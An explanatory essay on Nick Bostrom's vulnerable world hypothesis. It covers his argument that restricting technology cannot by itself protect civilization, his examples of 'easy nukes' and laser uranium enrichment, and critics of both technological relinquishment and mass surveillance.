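# Bostrom's argument that restricting technology cannot by itself protect civilization

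## The hypothesis and the four ways to survive a dangerous invention

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the first to state the idea carefully, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which also asked what could protect a civilization in that position. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites a 1945 speech by Bertrand Russell to the House of Lords as an early expression of the worry. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or would inevitably destroy itself. He was speaking of nuclear war, while Bostrom's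 question covers invention in general, including inventions that nobody has yet thought of.

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. Humanity has drawn many of both, and he judges their overall effect on human life so far to be overwhelmingly positive. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put balls back in the urn, since "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He defines "technology" very broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so a society that wanted to stop drawing balls would have to stop much more than engineering.

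In Anderson and Bostrom's *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected on stage that the urn makes the future look settled, since the black ball is either in there or not, whatever anybody decides. Bostrom answered that a civilization that keeps inventing will eventually draw all the balls, but that how people use a technology still depends on human choice. His argument requires only weak assumptions about those choices, such as that a few people among millions would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. He also said that the urn may hold golden balls, inventions that help protect against black ones, but that he did not know in which order the balls would come out.

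### What the hypothesis claims

In its exact form the hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom writes, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for a world order like today's, with three features:

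- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly disfavours.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
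- Diverse motivations. People and states have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

In international relations, "anarchy" usually means that no authority stands above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Societies survive these failures today, but the consequences could be far worse if individuals could cause much more destruction.

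Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. For comparison, he notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. He also defines a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at human extinction. He chose the lower bar because he wants to know how bad the default outcome would have to be before people who dislike surveillance or world government could reasonably accept more of both. The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a world could be vulnerable in this sense and still recover from the disaster.

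Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, approves of this approach because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He expects a continuum of positions between the two. He cautions against dismissing the vulnerable end with the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and who predicted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. The example is a good reason for humility about what physics or biology may still allow, but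 it is not evidence that a black ball exists.

### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's most detailed example of a black ball, and of restrictions failing to contain one, is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". It starts from a real event on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb could have been made by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

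Szilard realizes that he must keep this secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, but giving the reason would spread the dangerous knowledge. Meanwhile, general progress in physics brings the insight within reach of any inventive student.

In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, as they did in real life. This time the government tries to ban all nuclear physics outside its own high-security laboratories without telling the public why. Bostrom assumes that it has the political support and a favourable Supreme Court. University physics departments close, and groups of expelled researchers try to guess the secret. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret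 in protest. Government employees let things slip, and spies inform foreign governments. Even if nothing leaked, scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently.

Bostrom notes that when many people can each release a secret on their own, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty as their number grows. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of releasing it, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 people and a 1% chance each, this is about 5%.

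Once people know how to make the bomb, the government can only try to restrict the materials. Metal is too widely used to eliminate. After nuclear explosions in a few cities, the public might accept a ban on glass and the seizure of batteries and magnets, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time and some people would have hidden supplies. Nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what happens destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under informants and police raids, and may be executed on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together any more, and the danger returns as soon as a recovering society relearns how to make sheet glass and electric current.

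The real Szilard had somewhat more success with secrecy than the fictional one. The historian Spencer Weart describes his efforts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In early 1939 Szilard and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold results on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. The group at Columbia University delayed its papers, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, partly because its members found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and their results prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany. But in mid-1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, and within weeks the committee was censoring the whole field. Enrico Fermi had already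 reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists concluded that it would not and committed themselves to deuterium, which they could never get enough of.

The effect of this is hard to judge. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its case study by Katja Grace, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but the delay may have mattered little because the project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. In 1940, a bomb still required a vast industrial effort, so withholding a result could significantly delay a rival. In the "easy nukes" scenario, no such effort is needed, so a single leak is enough to defeat secrecy. The scenario therefore supports only the limited claim that restrictions fail when the dangerous idea is simple and its ingredients are widely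 available.

Our own survival may be evidence against the existence of such an idea. Anderson suggested to Bostrom that if nuclear explosions were easy to set off, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance. Nielsen makes the same point about arrangements of molecules. Only an infinitesimal fraction of them have arisen in nature over billions of years, and those arose at random, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones. This is a sound answer to the argument from survival, but it does not establish how many dangerous arrangements there are.

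### Four types of vulnerability

A technology can also be a black ball without giving ordinary people the means to cause mass destruction. Bostrom sorts civilizational vulnerabilities into four types, according to who would do the damage and why.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not qualify as vulnerable. The world would qualify if the same team could, with the same effort, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single point of release, because one success anywhere would be enough.

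In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Many nuclear strategists credit the relative stability of the later Cold War to each superpower's ability to absorb an attack and still strike back, above all from submarines the enemy could not find. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. In a crisis, each side might then attack only because it feared the other was about to. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later *Aeon* essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe, makes the scenario worse by supposing that the weapons are also easy to hide, so neither side could check whether the other was keeping to a disarmament treaty. A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, could be a real Type-2a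 case if competition pushed a developer to launch its system before it was safe.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. None of them needs to be powerful or wish anyone harm. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions from ordinary activities such as driving raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

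Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden accident risk, which people adopt in good faith and which inadvertently devastate civilization. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility put its probability at practically nil. Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake, as happened before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. An earlier calculation, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, happened to be correct.

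Whether a disaster is Type-0 or Type-2a depends on what well-coordinated people would have done. If they too would have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks, the disaster is bad luck and counts as Type-0. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, Bostrom would count that as Type-2a.

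### Four routes to stabilization

A black ball in the urn would not mean that civilization is doomed. Some vulnerabilities close when a defence becomes affordable, and where no defence is possible people may still be able to keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe, which is what Bostrom means by stabilization. Bostrom lists four possible ways of achieving it:

1. Restrict technological development.
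2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human spread of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

The four routes follow from the wording of the hypothesis. Changing motives, preventive policing and global governance would each remove one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition. Restricting technology leaves that condition in place and targets the opening clause instead, because the hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues. A complete halt would therefore work by definition, provided it came before anyone drew the black ball. Bostrom accepts this and points to the conditional himself when he introduces the four routes.

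Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. A halt in a few chosen fields would do less harm and is much easier to imagine, but it can protect only against black balls from those fields, and dangerous fields can be hard to identify in advance. Before Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, one of the world's leading physicists saw nothing in nuclear energy to worry about.

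## Bostrom's case that restriction is not enough

Bostrom deals with technological relinquishment, which means giving up the development of technology either in general or in chosen dangerous areas, in little more than a page. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since "technology" includes ideas and institutions as well as machines, a general halt would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere in the world.
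2. Nobody can realistically bring that about.
3. If somebody did, the result would be "permanent stagnation". He counts this as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction.
4. A general halt is therefore not an acceptable way to protect civilization.
5. Holding back a few especially dangerous technologies is more realistic and can be worthwhile, but it mostly buys time.
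6. Time is not enough if protection stays much harder to develop than the means of destruction.
7. Restriction therefore cannot protect civilization against black balls in general.

The third premise depends on the word "permanent". A 50-year halt would not be permanent stagnation, and a civilization might resume development with its prospects intact. It would then draw from the same urn of possible inventions as before, so the halt would have helped only if people had used it to prepare. In a note on natural disasters, Bostrom also lists reasons why someone might count delay itself as a harm: people alive now are dying of old age, better technology could end some present suffering, and a natural disaster could strike in the meantime.

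### Laser enrichment

Bostrom's example of a technology worth holding back is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and commercial plants now raise that share with centrifuges. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, models a process in which a laser makes the molecules containing uranium-235 vibrate in a jet of cooling gas. The vibrating molecules condense less readily than the others, which partly separates the two.

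Bostrom argues that any method of making weapons-grade uranium with less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for this. He thinks enrichment would ideally become harder and more expensive.

The article he cites is R. Scott Kemp's 2012 warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about SILEX, the leading laser process. In *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation*, Loehrke and Cochran (2012) quote Kemp's proposal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold a commercial licence unless a review of the proliferation risks came out in the project's favour. The NRC issued the licence on 25 September 2012, according to its page on the company developing SILEX, *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*.

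The American Physical Society had already asked the NRC to make every applicant for an enrichment licence assess the proliferation risks. The NRC rejected the petition in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), reasoning that companies lack the intelligence needed for a meaningful assessment and that any worry about foreign interest in the technology was primarily a matter for the President and Congress. It added that the executive branch had assessed SILEX before allowing its transfer from Australia.

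Low uranium prices then stalled the project, according to *SILEX*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. GLE gave up its licence in January 2021 during a change of ownership but kept developing the process, and in September 2025 it announced a successful large-scale demonstration. On 1 December 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the regulator had licensed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, to enrich uranium to as much as 8%. The NRC completed its review in 16 months, two months ahead of schedule (NRC, 2026). GLE has not yet made a final investment decision.

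Eight per cent is far below weapons grade, so the danger lies mainly in what other countries might do with the technique. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the nonproliferation group Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a 2016 estimate for a plant making about 30 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. The plant could be smaller than a basketball court and would use less electricity than a centrifuge plant, and many of its components have ordinary industrial and medical uses. NTI adds that a covert programme would still require rare expertise and powerful lasers, and CSIS considers the process well beyond the ability of terrorist groups. Laser enrichment is therefore a long way from "easy nukes", though it would make it easier for a technically capable state to build a bomb in secret.

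The benefits also go beyond slightly cheaper electricity. The United States imports more than 70% of its enriched uranium, according to NTI, and the Paducah plant could more than double domestic output. CSIS concludes that governments should regulate the technology rather than halt it.

This history matters to Bostrom's argument mainly because the project went ahead even though conditions favoured restraint. Experts had recognized the danger early, one company held the exclusive rights, and one regulator could have refused permission. The project was delayed for years, mainly by the uranium market. That accidental delay did little good, because international safeguards are still designed for centrifuges, according to both NTI and CSIS. The case suggests that a delay is of little use unless somebody develops the protection in the meantime, though one case does not prove that targeted restraint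 always fails.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom takes account of this in his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He first proposed it in 2002 for existential risks and here extends it to lesser devastation. Even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the order matters, because a defence that exists before the corresponding weapon can prevent the damage. If the weapon has to come first, a shorter gap leaves less time for disaster. The date of an invention also matters, because the world's ability to handle it may change. Delay reduces the risk if civilization is gradually becoming more competent.

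The principle makes no sense in the original urn, where nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore gives the balls different textures that correlate with colour, so a person can feel that a ball is probably dangerous before drawing it. He also connects some of the balls with elastic bands, so pulling one out drags others along, and replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors scrambling for "gold and glory, and citations".

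Some of the resulting advice is simple. Bostrom tells researchers not to work on laser isotope separation, bioweapons, or forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. He says they should think twice before speeding up enabling tools such as DNA synthesis machines. Instead of these machines being sold to anyone, a few closely monitored companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service. He also wants to speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. Other cases are much harder to judge, and he admits that applying the principle correctly is a difficult strategic task.

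Bostrom responds to the common objection that if one scientist refuses to develop something, somebody else will. He argues that a scientist's work normally has at least some effect on when a discovery happens. If it had none, the work would waste time and money, and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a one-month shift could matter if the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are in place.

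This is a good reply to someone who thinks that refusing makes no difference to timing, but a weaker one to someone who cares about who makes the discovery. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Whether they welcomed the bomb's arrival on a given date could depend on which country built it.

### What a delay can and cannot do

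Bostrom does not quantify the value of delay, but an invented example illustrates it. If a new technology carries a 1% risk of disaster each month until a defence is ready, and the months are independent, the probability of a disaster within *n* months is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Time until a defence is ready | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 11% |
| 24 months | about 21% |
| No defence within 50 years | over 99% |

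Cutting the time between the arrival of the dangerous technology and the arrival of a defence from 24 months to 12 nearly halves the probability of disaster, whether people delay the technology or speed up the defence. If no defence ever comes, delaying the technology only postpones the dangerous period. Halving the monthly risk would not be enough either, because the probability of disaster over 50 years would still be about 95%.

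The near-certainty in the last row comes from assuming that the monthly risk never falls. If that risk halved every two years, the total would level off at just under 30%. So the conclusion that restriction is not enough depends on some vulnerabilities carrying a risk that nothing reduces. Bostrom has in mind cases where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where attackers would keep the advantage even after civilization had developed nearly everything it feasibly could. He does not prove that any such case exists, but he suggests that nuclear weapons may be one, because technology that protects against them may be impossible.

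### Secrecy, material controls, caution and motives

Besides slowing research, people could hide dangerous knowledge, restrict access to the materials or be more careful. Bostrom accepts that each measure can help against particular threats, but each fails against at least some types of vulnerability.

In a Type-1 case, secrecy and material controls can both fail, as they do in "easy nukes", although controls work well when an ingredient is rare and hard to make, such as weapons-grade uranium. Threats of punishment cannot stop the apocalyptic residual, even if every offender is certain to be caught. One laboratory's caution provides almost no protection when any other laboratory or hobbyist could do the damage.

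In a Type-2a case such as "safe first strike", the dangerous states already have the knowledge and the weapons, so neither can be hidden from them. A state that holds back unilaterally may only expose itself to a less scrupulous rival. In a Type-2b case such as severe global warming, the harm comes from acts like driving, which involve no secret, and one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference.

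Caution is most useful in a Type-0 case, because a careful team might discover the hidden danger in time. But Bostrom points out that this helps only if less careful teams do not go ahead afterwards, and that a risk assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

Bostrom's evidence on secrecy is mostly discouraging. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies order inventors to keep their inventions secret, but inventors can avoid such orders by not applying for a patent. American agencies failed to stop the publication of strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s, and the argument over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to them. But he concedes that this record is biased, because a successful attempt to suppress a discovery might leave no public trace.

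Changing people's motives has similar limits. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require hundreds of willing destroyers or just one. If the required number could fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the number of such people would matter in only about 5–10% of cases. Better motives could do more in a Type-2a case, where only a few governments have to change their attitudes. Bostrom says "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

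### Why he turns to policing and global governance

That leaves two routes to stabilization. Bostrom argues that Type-1 vulnerabilities may require extremely effective preventive policing. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 who might destroy a city. Arresting them after an attack would be useless, so the state would have to notice their preparations. Whether it could would depend on how long those preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from innocent activity.

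Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other safeguards monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways governments could use such a system.

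Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 figure is a threshold for affordability, not an estimate of the system's actual cost. He thinks the system might save money at that price because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

Domestic surveillance does not solve a Type-2a vulnerability, because the state itself is the danger. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may even have made past wars worse, since modern states could tax, conscript and spread propaganda so effectively. These cases require effective global governance. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check that none were rebuilt. This authority could be a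 shared institution or, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

Some dangers would require both policing within states and global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, every state would have to police its population. A single state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others, and it would take global governance to make that state comply. Most Type-2b problems, such as pollution, call for less surveillance. Polluters do their damage slowly, so governments can penalize them afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, provided all the major states agree to enforce the rules.

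Bostrom claims that policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities", not all of them. Good coordination does not prevent a Type-0 disaster, because a powerful world authority could also misjudge the risk. He acknowledges in a note that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions.

### Building the capacity before the danger appears

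Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait until a black ball comes into view before accepting stronger controls. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom allows that governments might have tried harder if the danger had been greater, but he calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization. As a counterexample to the Cold War record, he cites the Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed the depletion of the ozone layer.

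Treaties take years to negotiate and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but a government could have far less warning than that. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a paper in *Science* and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. A government might then have only hours or days to act. It might even need to act before people recognized the danger, if they denied it or if officials could not explain it without giving the method away.

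One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would already create some risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also argues that a system carefully designed and begun in calm conditions might keep a frightened government from building a worse one during a crisis.

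Bostrom presents his argument as one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether these changes would be desirable all things considered, and does not recommend that governments build the Panopticon or create a world state. He explains that he says almost nothing about the possible harms partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak.

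His practical suggestions are much more modest. He would start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, for example by tracking key biotechnology equipment, requiring background checks for staff in certain laboratories and making suppliers verify their customers' identities.

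## Critics who would control technology at its source, and critics of the remedy

Some of Bostrom's critics think he gives up too early on controlling technology. Others think his two remaining options, preventive policing and global governance, are more dangerous than the inventions they would guard against, and several critics hold both views.

### A map of dangerous technologies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, quotes Bostrom's verdict that general relinquishment looks "exceedingly unpromising" and answers with a story about his car. It has broken down, and he has no idea which of its tens of thousands of parts failed. Repairing a car "in its general form" therefore looks exceedingly unpromising too. But he takes it to a mechanic instead of buying a new one or asking the manufacturer to monitor every part. The mechanic has a rough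 mental map of what the groups of parts do and which ones tend to wear out. Ćirković wants a similar map of possible technologies, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

Ćirković also objects to the timing of Bostrom's measures. Weak policing, weak global governance and mixed motives matter after a dangerous technology exists, and he thinks it makes more sense to start with invention itself. He believes a map is possible because even a lone genius must develop and test an invention in steps, usually building on related technologies. The mapmakers could use patent analysis, surveys of experts and "exploratory engineering", which studies what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build later.

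Much of this is compatible with Bostrom's position. His remark about general relinquishment concerns stopping nearly all invention, not making targeted changes as a mechanic does to a car. His amended urn, in which a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour, already allows some foresight. Ćirković concedes that mapping could count as the "risk assessment" that Bostrom recommends, and he presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies. But Bostrom's reservation that risk assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure then applies to the map as well. Ćirković says little about how to enforce a ban on the branches marked as dangerous.

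The map is also unlikely to be accurate enough. A mechanic has seen many similar cars break down, but nobody has watched another civilization develop its technology. Ćirković answers such doubts with famous cases of misplaced pessimism, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. These cases weaken his argument as much as they support it, because they show leading thinkers misjudging what was possible. A better example, which he gives in a note, is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel describing nuclear war, which helped to inspire Szilard. Wells had marked that area as dangerous 19 years before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, but it would have been hard to know in 1914 which novel's warnings to take seriously.

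An accurate map would also show destructive people where to look. Nielsen compares dangerous knowledge to the demons in folk stories that anyone can summon by saying their true name. His example is Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. He would still have needed plutonium, which governments control. If the ingredients were common, the mapmakers would have to keep their most useful findings secret and would face the same problem of leaks as the government in "easy nukes".

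### Whether development has to continue

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues, and some critics say we need not assume that it will. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accuse the school of thought Bostrom belongs to of technological determinism, the belief that technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Cremer was then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

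Cremer and Kemp's main counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp say it seems to have curtailed further research. They also argue that economic competition does not always select the most efficient machine. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners could put steam engines in cities, where many people were desperate for work.

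The weather treaty is good evidence that states can sometimes restrain a militarily useful technology. Bostrom does not deny this, since he supports holding back particularly dangerous fields. The treaty is weak evidence about black balls, because it prohibits a use rather than the research, and lengthening a monsoon takes the resources of a state.

Cremer and Kemp question whether differential technological development is any easier than an outright ban. Differential development would require someone to judge, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be most dangerous, and then adjust the speed of many connected fields across the world. A ban would be simpler to state, although whoever imposed it would still have to know what to prohibit. Bostrom's principle does not exclude bans, since he counts strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention as one way of applying it.

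Cremer and Kemp's most important objection concerns what humanity would lose if technological progress halted. Bostrom calls permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe because he defines humanity's potential to include technological maturity. On this definition, they point out, people could live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. They doubt that many people would put such a future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They also see no convincing analysis showing that humanity could not protect itself from asteroids and volcanoes with existing technology and more money. They cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for the risk of human extinction from natural hazards.

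Someone who rejects the definition can therefore reject the claim that a halt would be an existential catastrophe. A halt would still do great harm to people who need better medicine or cheaper energy. Bostrom's practical objection, that nobody could stop invention everywhere, also does not depend on any view about humanity's potential.

Other critics doubt that the apocalyptic residual is large or capable enough to justify drastic measures. Most terrorists have goals beyond destruction, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less competent. If so, governments might do enough by screening laboratory staff, keeping some results unpublished and controlling materials. This argument is plausible for weapons that require skill but much less so for something like "easy nukes", and it does not address arms races, pollution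 or accidents, which can cause a disaster that nobody wants.

These critics often overstate Bostrom's support for surveillance. Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", although he leaves open whether such measures would be desirable overall. They anticipate the defence that the Panopticon is only a thought experiment, and reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and then promoted the idea in a TED talk, a podcast and a magazine essay. In the sentence they quote from the box, Bostrom describes what civilization would need to have a general capacity to handle certain black balls, but he does not recommend building it. They are right, though, that a government which already wanted more surveillance could make use of his claim.

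### Dangers of the remedy

In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry mainly discuss Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who proposed treating humanity's survival as a security problem. They discuss Bostrom's paper only in passing, as the most dramatic sign of where such thinking can lead. They draw on securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. A threat normally has a direct path to harm, whereas a risk is only a condition that might make harm possible. If governments use security powers against risks, it becomes hard to say what they should leave alone. This objection applies strongly to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

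Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Bostrom gives them some reason for concern, since his hypothesis does not require global governance to be able to act by "fully legitimate means" alone. Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would become more oppressive only in proportion to the danger. But the officials who estimated the danger might be the ones who gained power from a high estimate.

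Cremer and Kemp offer historical evidence of this kind of abuse. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. That is a correlation, and governments that were coping badly may have used more emergency powers as a result.

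A world government would have to stay in power to prevent catastrophes. Some critics argue that it would therefore suppress opposition and block harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would have reasons to seek dangerous weapons, and Bostrom allows that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from rebuilding theirs. Governments also fail to solve problems already within their power, such as wasteful farm subsidies. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make "safe first strike" trivial to solve, but he assumes that the authority would use its power for that purpose.

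Some defenders of open technological progress would rather speed up all invention, so that protective technologies arrive sooner. This proposal is weak because protective technologies can take longer to deploy than harmful ones. One person might release a new pathogen within days of discovering it, while a vaccine discovered at the same time would still have to be manufactured and distributed to billions of people.

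Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may produce the people its police are trying to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify still more surveillance. He supports this with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology but does not estimate the size of the effect.

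An increase in the apocalyptic residual would have to be large to matter much. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5–10%. On the assumption behind that guess, doubling it would change the outcome in only another 5–10% of cases, and a tenfold increase would do so in roughly 17–33%. The same reasoning suggests that Ćirković's own proposal to deradicalize people would have a limited effect.

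Bostrom acknowledges many of these dangers. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. He would require several parties to approve each use of the surveillance system and let each official see only the information needed for a particular decision. He says that such a system might be "somewhat resistant" to abuse but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

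His case for starting such a project early, while conditions are calm, is stronger if a frightened public would accept extreme measures. He expects that if nuclear explosions destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

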